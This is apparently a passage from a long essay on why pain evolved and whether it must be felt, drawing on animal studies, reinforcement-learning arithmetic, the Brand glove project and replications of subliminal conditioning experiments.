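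Three years later Ewan Smith, Gary Lewin and colleagues traced the insensitivity to acid to Nav1.7, the same channel that the Pakistani children lacked. Acid opens channels that excite a nociceptor, but it also partly blocks the sodium channels that the cell needs to fire. In most mammals the excitation is stronger. In the naked mole-rat, a short stretch of Nav1.7 is negatively charged, whereas the human version is positively charged, and this makes the block much stronger. Acid therefore acts on the mole-rat's nociceptors rather like a local anaesthetic. The channel otherwise works, so the animal avoids the injuries suffered by children who lack Nav1.7.

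In 2019 Ole Eigenbrod, Lewin and colleagues tested eight other African rodents with acid, capsaicin and allyl isothiocyanate, the irritant in mustard oil and wasabi. The Cape mole-rat and the East African root rat did not react to acid, the Natal mole-rat did not react to capsaicin, and the highveld mole-rat did not react to allyl isothiocyanate. The root rat belongs to a different family from the mole-rats but also lives underground. Two separate lineages therefore lost the same kind of pain in similar conditions, which is some evidence that selection was responsible.

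The highveld mole-rat has a different molecular change. Its sensory nerve cells make unusually large amounts of a channel called NALCN, which constantly leaks a small current through the membrane. This leak keeps the signal from the irritant too weak to set off an impulse. After receiving a drug that blocks NALCN, the animals began to behave as if the irritant hurt them. Highveld mole-rats share their burrows with Natal droptail ants, whose stings hurt related species, and the change probably allows them to live where other mole-rats cannot.

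These explanations are plausible but partly guesswork, because no one has compared the survival of mole-rats with and without the changes. A trait can also decay because it is no longer useful, as eyes do in cave fish. The insensitivity to capsaicin has no obvious explanation. Chillies come from the Americas, so African rodents cannot have lost their response to capsaicin in order to eat them. The insensitivity may be a by-product of another change, or a defence against a different substance that acts on the same channel.

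Grasshopper mice are more convincing evidence because their pain system has gained something as well as lost something. The southern grasshopper mouse of North American deserts eats bark scorpions. A bark scorpion's sting is extremely painful to people and house mice because the venom activates Nav1.7, which makes nociceptors fire. Ashlee Rowe and colleagues reported in 2013 that house mice licked their paws for minutes after an injection of the venom. Grasshopper mice licked theirs for only a few seconds, less than they did after an injection of salt water.

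The venom does activate Nav1.7 in grasshopper mice, but it also blocks a second sodium channel, Nav1.8, which nociceptors need to carry the impulse onwards. Toxins in the venom can bind to the grasshopper mouse's Nav1.8 and block it because the channel differs in a few amino acids from that of house mice, in which the venom has no effect on Nav1.8. While the effect lasts, the venom also works as a general painkiller, and grasshopper mice that had received it reacted less to formalin.

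The grasshopper mouse gets a meal that few competitors can tolerate, and it still feels pain normally at all other times. It also resists the venom's lethal effects. Without that resistance, a mouse that ignored the sting would probably die, so the pain may have become unnecessary only once the sting was no longer a serious threat.

### When escape matters more than the wound

An animal that stopped to nurse a wound while a predator was still attacking would be unlikely to survive. Nervous systems can reduce pain in such emergencies. *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses* defines this effect, called stress-induced analgesia, as a weaker pain response after exposure to stress. In severe danger, the body releases endorphins, its own opioids, which lower sensitivity to pain. Nerve pathways from the brain to the spinal cord can also reduce the incoming signals, and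 Williams notes that they do so when an animal has to flee, hunt or forage.

In 1985 Laurie Lester and Michael Fanselow showed that rats responded less to a painful stimulus after exposure to a cat, and that an opioid-blocking drug prevented this. Without the drug result, the change in behaviour would have been ambiguous, because a frightened rat tends to freeze, and a freezing rat does not lick a sore paw however much it hurts.

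The nervous system has dedicated ways of turning pain down, and a predator can trigger them. Both facts, especially the second, would be odd if pain were just an unavoidable result of injury, which is a reason to think that selection has shaped when pain occurs as well as whether it occurs. However, this argument rests on apparent good design and lacks the count of survivors that makes the squid experiment valuable.

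During the Second World War, Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist, questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers in hospitals near the front in Italy. About a third reported no pain and another quarter only slight pain. Roughly three-quarters did not want pain relief when he asked, though they had received no morphine for some hours. In 1956 Beecher compared soldiers with civilians who had had surgery, and found that more than 80 per cent of the civilians wanted a painkiller. He thought the groups differed because soldiers saw a wound as a way out of the battle and perhaps a journey home, while civilians saw an operation as a misfortune.

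These soldiers are a poor example of pain giving way to the need to escape, though textbooks often cite them as one. Beecher spoke to them hours after they were hit, when they were in hospital and out of immediate danger. On the usual evolutionary account, pain should have returned by then to keep them still. He also noticed that men who reported no pain from a severe wound complained as loudly as anyone else about a clumsily placed needle. A flood of endorphins doesn't easily explain this, because it should have dulled the pain of the needle too.

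The comparison with civilians is also open to doubt. A surgical incision is a different injury from a shell wound, and some of the soldiers had received morphine earlier in the day. Soldiers may also be reluctant to admit pain to an officer, especially when others nearby are more badly wounded.

In 1982 Ronald Melzack, Patrick Wall and T. C. Ty questioned 138 patients at a civilian emergency clinic, and 37 per cent said they had felt no pain when they were injured. Most of these people began to hurt within an hour or so. Their injuries did not get them out of a war, so Beecher's explanation cannot be the whole story, and many of them had no danger to flee either. The delay might be a crude emergency response to any sudden injury, or it might reflect where their attention was. Beecher's reports do show that the severity of a wound is a poor guide to how much it hurts, but the better evidence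 that danger suppresses pain comes from rats.

### Signals, behaviour and experience

In people, the evidence about pain includes what they say. The older children in Cox and colleagues' families had worked out which events ought to hurt and acted as if they were in pain after a football tackle, so anyone who only watched them play would have wrongly concluded that they felt pain. By contrast, the 37-year-old woman had never felt pain before she gave birth, but afterwards developed symptoms that she readily described as pain. Her doctors had to rely largely on her description.

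Squid and mole-rats cannot tell us whether they feel pain. Walters points out that conscious feeling is not directly accessible in such animals, and that even learned avoidance is not specific to pain, since an electric shock might cause something more like itching or pins and needles. The animal behaviour researcher Robert Elwood told Lee that the squid results are consistent with squid feeling pain, and that Crook and colleagues were careful not to claim that they do. The results are equally consistent with squid feeling nothing but becoming more alert after an injury and jetting away sooner.

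In the other animals, too, the anaesthetic in the squid's arm, the altered sodium channels and the rats' opioids all act on nerve signals, and the researchers measured behaviour or deaths. Walters concludes that selection on pain mechanisms probably worked mainly through the behaviour that pain-like states produce. To show selection on the feeling itself, researchers would need animals with the same nerve signals but different feelings, and no one knows how to produce such animals or whether they are possible.

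## Why does a warning have to hurt?

Paul Brand was a British surgeon who treated leprosy patients in India and later worked in the United States. In an article adapted from his memoir, he writes that if he could choose one gift for people with leprosy, it would be pain. He spent years trying to build an artificial substitute for pain, starting with a warning that did not hurt.

### Brand's artificial pain system

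Gwern Branwen summarises Brand's account of the project in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Patients who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes would wear gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned them of danger. They ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on brought an immediate benefit, while the injury would come later. The researchers then added electric shocks, but patients switched the device off when they wanted to do something dangerous and switched it on again afterwards. Brand considered this behaviour the ultimate reason the project failed.

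The first version suggests that people may not act on a warning just because they understand it. The second is harder to interpret. Its electric shocks hurt, but they still failed as a warning because patients could turn them off. The device may therefore have differed from ordinary pain as much in having an off switch as in how it felt. The patients were also conscious of every signal, painful or not, so the project did not test whether a signal they couldn't feel could protect their hands. Branwen's summary also doesn't give the number of patients who behaved this way.

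One of Brand's patients had something like a natural version of the painless alarm. Tanya was born without normal pain, but she felt a tingling when she burnt herself or bit a finger. She rather enjoyed the tingling, especially when it alarmed the adults around her. As a toddler she bit off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood, and by the age of 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Some information about her injuries evidently reached her brain, but it did not protect her. However, a toddler cannot know what a tingle means for her future, and an adult might have made better use of the same sensation.

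A more recent glove does not rely on patients obeying a warning. The University of Cape Town describes a stretchable glove with sensors for temperature, pressure, roughness and humidity. It records how patients use their hands in tasks such as cooking and cutting wood. The record shows where ulcers are likely to form, so patients can take care of those places. This works only because someone looks at the record later and already wants to protect the fingers.

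An animal can't know that an infected foot will reduce the number of its offspring, so a neutral report of damage would give it no reason to act. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dolega and colleagues (2025) propose that feelings evolved to give the animal an approximate value for its own state, already marked as good or bad. According to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, they also think that feelings became goals in themselves, so that animals began to pursue pleasure even where it did not help them survive. The proposal explains why a useful alarm has to include a judgement as well as a fact, but not why the judgement has to be painful, since it could also take the form of more or less pleasure.

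### More or less pleasure

Vacchablogga's *The evolution of pain* (2020) describes an imaginary creature that feels strong pleasure when its legs are healthy and mild pleasure when they are broken. It would seem to have enough motive to protect its legs. People choose chocolate ice cream over vanilla because they enjoy it more, even though vanilla doesn't hurt. A creature that felt only pain also seems possible. It could be motivated to eat if hunger hurt more than eating did, much as people accept a root canal because the alternative is worse. So the puzzle is why animals have both pleasure and pain.

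The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes this precise. Suppose a learner receives a reward r at every time step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The learner tries to maximise the total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Now add the same number c to every reward. If the learner goes on for ever, the new total is

G′ = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ)

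Adding the same number to every reward raises the total for every course of action by the same amount, so the best one is still the best. Suppose a step with a broken leg earns a reward of −10, a step with a healthy leg earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Adding 12 turns these rewards into +2 and +12, and raises the total for every course of action by 120. The creature never receives a negative reward, but it still gains exactly as much as before from looking after its leg.

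Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, made the same point about a learner with a fixed lifespan in 2014, and again on his website, Reducing Suffering. If the learner lives for T steps and values them all equally, the shift adds c × T to the value of every course of action, so their ranking again stays the same.

### Where the sign starts to matter

The equivalence fails if the learner can choose when to stop. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and stopping gives 0 from then on. With γ at 0.9, continuing forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9), or −10, so the learner should stop. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes continuing worth 10, so the learner should continue.

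| Reward per step | Value of carrying on | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 0 | Stop |
| +1 | +10 | 0 | Carry on |

The shift now favours long lives, because a learner that lasts T steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which grows with T. A designer could cancel this by giving the learner an extra reward of c/(1 − γ), here 20, for stopping. Stopping would then beat carrying on by 10, as it did before the shift. So if the learner gets zero after it stops, zero is not an arbitrary point on the scale.

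This gives animals little reason to have pain. An animal that leaves a cold burrow keeps receiving rewards elsewhere, and the shift raises those rewards too. The shift makes a difference only when the rewards end, as they do at death. An all-positive scale would, if anything, be safer for a creature able to plan its own death.

The sign of a reward can also matter while an animal is still learning. Suppose an animal follows the learning rule from the hot-stove example with a learning rate of 0.3, always picks the action with the higher expected value, and starts by expecting 0 from both touching the stove and leaving it alone. As before, one burn worth −10 lowers the expected value of touching to −3, so the animal leaves the stove alone. If we add 12 to every reward, a burn counts as +2 and an unhurt hand as +12. One touch then raises the expected value of touching to 0.6, which is higher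 than the 0 the animal expects from leaving the stove alone, so it keeps touching the stove and never finds out that leaving it alone is worth 12.

Raising the animal's starting expectations by 12 or having it occasionally try things at random would solve this, but some such adjustment is necessary. A simple learner immediately tries something else after a negative reward, because the reward is worse than what it expects from things it has not tried.

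Vacchablogga gives a similar answer without the mathematics. Pain in itself gives a creature a motive to leave its present state, while pleasure gives it a motive to stay. A creature that could not compare the outcomes of different actions would have no reason to leave a mildly pleasant state, even if a much more pleasant one were available. Because the ability to compare outcomes took a long time to evolve, early animals may have needed pain, and later ones inherited it.

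The post's second answer concerns creatures that want enough pleasure but do not care about having more. If such a creature were sure of feeling well enough whatever happened, it might neglect its future. The threat of pain would give it a reason to take care. But this argument does not need a negative feeling, because a creature that counted anything below +5 as not good enough would try to escape a state worth +2. Both answers give good reasons for an animal to have one kind of state it tries to leave and another it tries to keep. But they assume that the first kind feels bad, as Spencer did in his definition of pain.

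Punishment may teach faster than reward, but some of its advantage seems to come from the information it provides, and a mild buzz could provide the same information. Tomasik quotes a review reporting that rats in early two-choice experiments learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone, and that people learned better from being told they were wrong. But with only two options, "wrong" also reveals the right answer, while "right" may only mean that a mistaken idea happened to work this time. A study with four categories found no difference between the two kinds of feedback.

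### Pearce's proposal and the injured robot

The philosopher David Pearce treats a life without pain as a practical goal. He imagines a future in which "gradients of well-being" motivate intelligent creatures, so that setbacks make them less happy without making them suffer. He points out that some people are depressed all their lives and others are almost always cheerful. Tomasik adds that people with very different usual moods can hold down jobs and take part in society, so a functioning mind does not seem to need a fixed amount of misery. He thinks the most cheerful people may already be close to what Pearce has in mind, except when they are in severe pain.

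A Scottish woman named Jo Cameron comes closer still. She has unusual variants of genes that affect the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, and she feels almost no pain. After a hip replacement at 65, she rated her pain 0 out of 10 every time except once, when she rated it 1. Very hot chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". She has managed an ordinary life, but she often burns or cuts herself, and sometimes notices a burn only from the smell. As a child she broke her arm and wasn't treated until it had set at an odd angle. Her arthritis was severe before anyone treated it. Pearce's proposal would require a drop in well-being large enough to make her look at her arm, which she seems to lack. Members of an Italian family, the Marsilis, feel pain only briefly. They too have broken bones and scars, though Branwen notes that they avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain.

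The computer scientist Len Schubert doubts that positive feelings alone could replace pain as a warning. Tomasik quotes his example of a robot that learns only from pleasure. If the robot enjoys taking care of an injured leg, it will try to get injured. If it enjoys avoiding injury, it will look for danger so that it can escape. If it is happier the safer it feels, it may ignore an injury that has already happened. Its designer could instead shift the whole scale upwards so that every feeling is positive. But if the robot behaves as before, it will still yell for help after an accident and act as if it were suffering. Schubert concludes that the pain would not then seem to have gone away.

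The first two designs share a fault that has also appeared in practice. Branwen mentions a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. It received a reward for getting nearer but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles to keep collecting the reward. If moving away had reduced its total reward by as much as moving closer increased it, a full circle would have earned nothing. Likewise, a robot that lost as much well-being from an injury as it regained from healing would have no reason to hurt itself. The loss need not take its well-being below zero, so Schubert's examples show that injury has to make the robot worse off, but not that it has to make the robot suffer.

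His last design is harder to answer because it concerns what the numbers mean. Tomasik accepts the objection. As a functionalist, he thinks a mental state's role in the whole system determines what kind of state it is. If shifting the numbers leaves all the processing and behaviour unchanged, he thinks it leaves the experience unchanged too. Computers even store negative numbers as strings of ones and zeros, without a minus sign. So relabelling −10 as +2 could not turn pain into pleasure. If Tomasik is right, Pearce's proposal requires real changes in how a mind works, not just a shift in the equation.

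Tomasik has tried several ways to draw the line between pleasure and pain, and he finds problems with all of them. One proposal is that pleasure is a state people want to create more of. Someone with a severe headache is glad when it becomes mild, but would not give themselves a mild headache for fun, whereas they would put on some music. But we cannot tell from these choices alone where zero is. They fit a scale on which a severe headache scores −6, a mild one −2, no headache −1 and music 0, which makes even having no headache slightly bad. They fit equally well if we add 1,048 to each score, which makes all four states good. Still, people clearly regard severe pain and intense pleasure as different in kind.

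Tomasik also suggests that pleasure means "things are good enough" and pain means "something has to change". A person enjoying a meal is content to continue, while a person with a burnt hand is not. Yet a patient in a dentist's chair stays still on purpose and feels pain anyway. Tomasik replies that the patient still wants to escape but is suppressing the urge. He says he remains very confused about the question, but he guesses that any working civilisation will need some systems that respond to bad news much as animals in pain do. He also thinks people could greatly reduce suffering without abolishing it.

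### If feelings are expensive

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that feelings use energy, so selection should favour animals that use them sparingly. Constant high pleasure would therefore be wasteful. To keep an animal away from fire, it takes less energy to make fire painful than to make everything else pleasant, just as it takes less to make food pleasant than to make everything else hurt. Tomasik points out that hunger is an exception, since it makes nearly everything except eating less comfortable.

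A small calculation shows how a penalty on feelings breaks the symmetry of the reward shift. Suppose a good outcome happens one time in ten and a bad one the other nine times, and the feelings they cause must be 10 points apart to motivate the animal properly. Suppose also that each feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, carries a penalty equal to the square of its strength.

| Feeling after a good outcome | Feeling after a bad outcome | Average cost |
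|---|---|---|
| +12 | +2 | 18 |
| +10 | 0 | 10 |
| +9 | −1 | 9 |
| 0 | −10 | 90 |

All four arrangements provide the same motivation, but the third is the least burdensome of all possible splits. Its average feeling is (0.1 × 9) − (0.9 × 1) = 0. So with this kind of burden, the best arrangement makes the average outcome feel neutral and keeps strong feelings for rare events. If the bad outcome were the rare one, the least burdensome arrangement would be +1 and −9. This roughly fits injuries, which are rare and hurt a great deal.

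Tomasik makes a related suggestion, based on the fact that nerve cells cannot fire at a negative rate. If a single group of cells represented everything from agony to bliss, it would have to fire steadily even when nothing was happening, so that it could slow down to signal pain. Separate systems for good and bad events can both stay nearly silent most of the time. On this view, the division between pleasure and pain is partly a result of how brains happen to be built, and an artificial mind might not need it.

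In 1995 Ng used a model of costly feelings to argue that there is probably more suffering than enjoyment in nature, where most animals die before they can breed. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in the model. The corrected version leaves open which of the two predominates. The calculation above shows that the answer can depend on how steeply the cost rises with a feeling's strength. If the cost rises with the square, total enjoyment (0.1 × 9) and total suffering (0.9 × 1) are equal. If it rises with the cube, the split with the lowest cost is +7.5 and −2.5, and suffering outweighs enjoyment by three to one. If it rises more slowly than the square, enjoyment outweighs suffering.

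The correction concerns the balance between suffering and enjoyment, so it does not affect the simpler argument that feelings that use a lot of energy should be rare. But nerve cells would use the same energy if their activity felt like nothing. So Ng's argument can explain why strong signals are rare and why they come in two kinds, but it doesn't explain why either kind is felt.

### A check on bad plans

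Branwen's explanation of why pain hurts begins with the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who in 2005 imagined a nervous system with no inner conflict. A person with this nervous system who had decided to run across hot desert sand to reach water would enjoy the run, because it was the right thing to do. Branwen asks what would happen if the plan were wrong, since the sand might be hotter than expected, the distance greater, or the water not there. A runner whose feelings depended on the plan would keep enjoying the run until their feet were ruined.

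In Branwen's view, a warning that people could dismiss would fail when they were most sure of a mistaken plan. Pain avoids this problem because it depends on the state of the body instead of on what the person believes, so a harmful plan hurts even if the person thinks it is right. People can still endure pain for a good enough reason, as when they have an injection or, in an extreme case, saw off a trapped hand to save their life. But the pain continues as long as the damage does, so a mistaken plan becomes harder to keep up over time.

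The behaviour of Brand's patients fits this well. They were intelligent adults with plans of their own who could switch off the warning and did. Branwen also compares pain with breathing, noting that people can starve themselves to death but can't kill themselves by deciding not to breathe.

Breathing also shows that a check on a person's plans can work without being felt. People feel a strong urge to breathe, but if they hold their breath until they pass out, breathing starts again while they are unconscious. Branwen's argument shows that the check should be hard to remove, but it doesn't explain why the check should be felt, since an unfelt reflex can be harder to remove than a pain.

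A feeling can also be hard to ignore without being painful. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Gary Drescher's example of the urge to sneeze. People find it very hard to resist, but not terrible. Drescher thinks the difference is that people make plans to escape or avoid pain, but seldom do so for sneezes. In his view, a state's badness consists of this tendency to plan against it.

Real pain is easier to overrule than the argument suggests. Brand complains that people in rich countries suppress it with medicine when they ought to ask what is wrong, and Branwen notes that injuries regularly end the careers of professional athletes. Natural selection may have made pain a check that was hard to remove for ancestors who had no painkillers.

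### Pain as the price of a plan

In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) look for a function of pain that a painless signal could not serve. They begin by ruling out withdrawal, which the reflex already handles, and learning, which requires only information about which action caused the burn. Motivation does not seem to need a feeling either, since engineers can give a self-driving car a reward function that penalises danger, and the car will avoid danger without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything.

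They then turn to the theory of costly signals, which biologists developed to explain how animals can trust each other's displays. In this theory, a signal stays reliable because it is a burden to the animal that sends it. In Amotz Zahavi's classic explanation of the peacock's tail, only a healthy male can bear the burden of a large one, so a peahen can rely on it as a sign of quality. Chicks in a nest compete for food by calling loudly, and the energy this takes discourages a chick that is not very hungry from calling as loudly as one that is.

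Kolodny and colleagues suggest that something similar happens within a single brain. They start from the actor-critic design for learning systems, but with many actors instead of one. Each actor is a process that promotes its own plan for a certain kind of situation. Suppose someone sees blackberries deep in a bramble thicket. One actor promotes reaching for them and another promotes pulling back from the thorns, but only one can control the arm.

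To gain control, an actor has to give up in advance some of the confidence its plan has earned in the past. Every actor gives up the same amount, which is easier for those that have more. Afterwards, the brain assesses the result, including how sweet the berries were and how badly the thorns scratched, and the actor gains or loses confidence accordingly. A plan whose results are regularly worse than predicted will run out of confidence and lose its influence. On this hypothesis, the pain of the thorns is the giving up of confidence, and pleasure restores it.

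Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt deducts 3 units of confidence from a plan and each success adds 5. A plan that works 80 per cent of the time gains 1 unit per attempt on average, because 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1. A plan that works 40 per cent of the time loses 1 unit per attempt on average, so if it starts with 10 units, it will run out after about ten attempts. A larger deduction makes the system stricter. With a deduction of 3, a plan has to work at least 60 per cent of the time to keep its place, and with a deduction of 4, at least 80 per cent.

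This would explain why people can go on doing something that hurts, which a simple alarm does not. A cook carrying a hot pot may hold on until it is back on the stove, because dropping it would be worse. In the model, the plan to hold on has enough confidence behind it to continue despite the pain. Kolodny and colleagues also suggest that the actors are located in loops of nerve cells that run from the cortex to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and back. These loops help to select one action and suppress the others. In the mouse they pass through about 50 distinct areas, so there would be room for many competing plans.

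The comparison with peacocks and chicks is limited because plans in one brain share the same genes and the same fate. Two chicks can cheat each other because each may leave offspring of its own, but there is no reason for selection to favour a plan that deceives its own animal. Kolodny and colleagues reply that signals can be unreliable through error as well as deceit, and that separate plans still compete for control. That is reasonable, but a brain can correct errors by keeping a good record of past results, and it is not obvious why that record should hurt.

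The hypothesis may also fail its own test. Kolodny and colleagues reject learning and motivation as the function of pain because a machine could do both with information alone. But an account of confidence in a plan is also information, and a machine could add to it or subtract from it without feeling anything. They ask why paying the cost has to be felt, but say that they do not aim to explain this. Instead, they treat the pain and the paying as the same thing, following a theory that identifies experience with certain patterns of brain activity. They acknowledge that rival theories must also equate pain with some process. Someone could equally say that pain is a prediction error, and then the theory that pain serves learning would no longer need a separate function for the feeling.

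Kolodny and colleagues answer "It isn't necessarily" when asked why pain should work better than a direct connection that suppresses the actor responsible for a bad result. The ancestors of animals that feel pain may have controlled their behaviour well without it. A system of competing actors and costs may then have evolved, and once it was in place, animals could not easily go back. Similarly, chicks may keep begging noisily if their parents cannot stop them from competing, even though a quieter arrangement would save everyone energy. On this account, pain may be the lasting result of a historical accident and not the best available design, though Kolodny and colleagues think that felt pain may also make behaviour more flexible, since an animal can put up with it now for the sake of something later.

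The hypothesis predicts that some activity in the loops represents the confidence behind each plan, separately from the activity that represents reward and prediction error. Painful experiences should reduce this confidence and successes should restore it. Finding only the familiar reward signals would count against the idea. Programmers could also test it by adding an up-front penalty of this kind to an ordinary actor-critic system and checking whether it learned better than the same system without one. If it did not, there would be little reason to think that selection favoured such a penalty in animals.

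Kolodny and colleagues warn that anyone who runs the second test must take care not to create artificial suffering. They write that it is "very much an open question" whether a programmer could build in the penalty without also producing the pattern of activity they identify with pain. If this is possible, an unfelt penalty would constrain the plans just as well.

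## Can reward and punishment work without being felt?

If animals can learn from reward and punishment without feeling them, the reinforcement account explains why animals have these signals but not why they feel them. The clearest candidate for such learning comes from rats whose hind legs no longer have a nerve connection to the brain.

### Learning in a severed spinal cord

Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, describe experiments on rats whose spinal cords they had cut at chest level. Signals from the hind legs still reached the lower part of the cord but could not reach the brain. Each rat rested in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and a wire taped to one paw, above a salt solution. When the leg hung low enough for the wire to touch the solution, a computer shocked a muscle in the shin. The shock made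 the leg bend, which lifted the wire out and ended the shock. Over 30 minutes, the rats held the leg up for longer and longer at a time, and so received less shock.

Each of these rats had a partner that received the same shocks at the same moments, whatever its own leg was doing. The partners' legs bent at each shock but did not stay up any longer as the session went on.

Earlier researchers had reported similar results, and the psychologist Russell Church and a colleague had shown why they might not involve learning. Two mechanical legs could produce such results without learning anything if they bent when shocked and then sank at slightly varying speeds. The first leg gets a shock as soon as it touches the solution, so it always leaves at once. The second gets a shock only when the first does, so it may touch down early and stay there until the next shock. The second leg therefore spends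 more time in the solution.

To get round this problem, Grau's group measured how long the leg stayed up after each bend. For each minute of training they calculated

average duration = (60 − seconds in the solution) / (number of bends + 1)

If a leg spends 20 seconds of a minute in the solution and bends 19 times, the average is 2 seconds. If it later spends 5 seconds there and bends 4 times, the average is 11 seconds. A mechanical leg would not show this rise and would, if anything, bend more often than its partner and stay up for less time.

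The researchers then gave shocks that depended on leg position to both groups and to a third group that had never been shocked. They adjusted the shocks so that every leg initially bent with the same force. The trained rats learned faster than the new ones, so they had retained something from their training. The partners did not learn at all, even though their legs bent most often. In later work, six minutes of shocks unrelated to leg position impaired learning for up to 48 hours. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the evidence on whether fish feel pain, adds that rats trained with one leg learn faster with the other.

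The rats did not learn if the shock began a tenth of a second late, but they learned as usual if only its end was delayed. They were therefore learning from the start of the shock, not from the relief when it stopped.

Some of what the rats retain lies outside the spinal cord. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) report in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* that once a rat had learned to hold its leg up, the leg stayed up even after they numbed the cord, cut the nerve to the muscle or removed the stretch of cord that does the learning. The leg dropped only when they blocked the chemical signal between nerve and muscle, so training had evidently strengthened that junction. The cord is still needed to learn the response, and the after-effects on the other leg show that the cord also changes.

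Other researchers, including Simon Lavaud and Aya Takeoka, have begun to identify the cells involved. Mice use one group of spinal nerve cells to learn a movement and another to recall it, without help from the brain, according to *Wired to learn and remember* (2024), the research institute VIB's account of their work. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that normal mice moved the leg to safety faster on a later day than on the first, and that stimulating the recall cells increased this speed by 80 per cent.

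Grau and colleagues write that their rats felt no pain from the shocks, because the pathway to the brain was cut. But the cut shows only that no signal from the shocks reached the brain. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued from the behaviour of headless frogs that the spinal cord has a consciousness of its own, and no experiment can completely rule this out. However, people with a completely severed cord report no feeling from their legs, and there is no independent evidence that the cord feels anything. If the cord feels nothing, punishment can change behaviour without being felt.

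But the learning is very limited. The shock already makes the leg bend, and training only prolongs the bend. Grau's group could not use the same shock to train the rat to straighten its leg, or use various rewards to train the bend. They suggest that the cord learns to associate a particular leg position with the shock, so the leg starts to bend again as it sinks towards that position. By contrast, a rat that learns to press a lever for food uses a movement that food does not trigger by itself. The spinal experiments don't show that this more flexible kind of learning can happen unfelt.

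### Symbols too brief to see

People can learn flexibly and say what they noticed. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) tested whether 20 people could learn which unfamiliar symbols to bet on without seeing them. Each symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled images that hid it. Participants then chose whether to bet. If they did, one symbol won them £1, another lost them £1 and a third had no effect. The researchers told participants to follow their intuition.

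By the end, participants chose correctly about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They won £7.50 on average. When the researchers finally showed them the symbols, they preferred the ones that had won them money, though none of them recalled seeing any before. In a separate test that asked whether two hidden symbols differed, they were right only 48 per cent of the time. Activity in part of the striatum followed the expected values and prediction errors of a learning rule much like the one for the hot stove.

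Two other participants could describe parts of the symbols and won unusually large amounts. Pessiglione and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, but their success shows how much a glimpse could help. The main awareness check came at the end of the experiment, so it could have missed occasional glimpses during learning.

The psychologist Lina Skora and her colleagues have since tried repeatedly to reproduce the effect. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (2020) reports two experiments. One hid the symbols much as before and used money as the reward. The other showed the symbols to one eye while a changing pattern in the other eye kept participants from being aware of them. It also replaced the money with a reward that people enjoy without having to learn its value. Participants did not learn in either experiment.

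The team also planned a registered replication, in which a journal accepts the design before the researchers collect the data, so that even a disappointing result is published. *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to follow the original design first and to try improved methods only if that succeeded. The entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* in FORRT's database of replications lists the 2023 result as a failed replication, with evidence that no unconscious learning took place.

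A later experiment, reported in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024), indicates how large the difference is. After every trial, the researchers asked participants whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. They discarded the 17 per cent of hidden-symbol trials on which people answered correctly and with confidence. They measured learning with a score called d′, which is zero if people treat winning and losing symbols alike.

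| Symbols during learning | Average d′ |
|---|---|
| Visible | 2.90 |
| Hidden, after removing trials with signs of awareness | 0.03 |

The margin of error on the second figure runs from about −0.1 to 0.2, whereas the 2008 experiment had suggested a score of around 0.7. A very small effect remains possible, but not one of the size first reported. Even people who had learned the symbols in plain view performed at chance once the symbols were hidden. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) then gave people 400 practice trials to build a habit. Hidden symbols did not trigger the habit either in the 75 people they analysed.

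Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), however, in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found that people did learn from unseen symbols as long as they attended to the right part of the screen. Garofalo, Sagliano and colleagues (2020), in *Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice*, found that an unseen cue already paired with a reward made people more likely to choose similar rewards, but not the exact reward it had been paired with. On balance, the evidence is against unconscious learning in this kind of task, but Skora took part in all the studies described here that failed to find it, so work by independent groups would be valuable.

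The participants may have failed to learn because the hidden symbols produced too weak a signal in the brain, rather than because they were unaware of them. Researchers hide a symbol by showing it briefly, faintly or in competition with something else, which weakens the signal. A weak signal would also explain why the participants did not see the symbols.

### An unseen cue is not an unfelt reward

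In all these learning experiments, participants could not see the symbol but could see whether they had won or lost, and they presumably felt at least slightly pleased or annoyed. So even if the 2008 result had held up, it would have shown only that people can learn without noticing what predicts a reward. The reward itself might still have to be felt. The later failures likewise show at most that people have to notice the symbol.

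In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy and colleagues take Skora's experiments as strong evidence that learning from the results of one's actions requires awareness. They conjecture that this is because rewards must be felt to guide complex behaviour. The conjecture may be correct, but the experiments never varied whether the reward was felt.

One of these studies, *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022), measured a bodily reaction to the outcomes. The heart normally slows more after bad feedback than after good, but this difference appeared only when participants had noticed the symbol. They could see they had lost a token in either case, so the reaction probably reflects a broken expectation more than displeasure at losing. Participants who didn't know which symbol had appeared had no particular expectation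 about the outcome.

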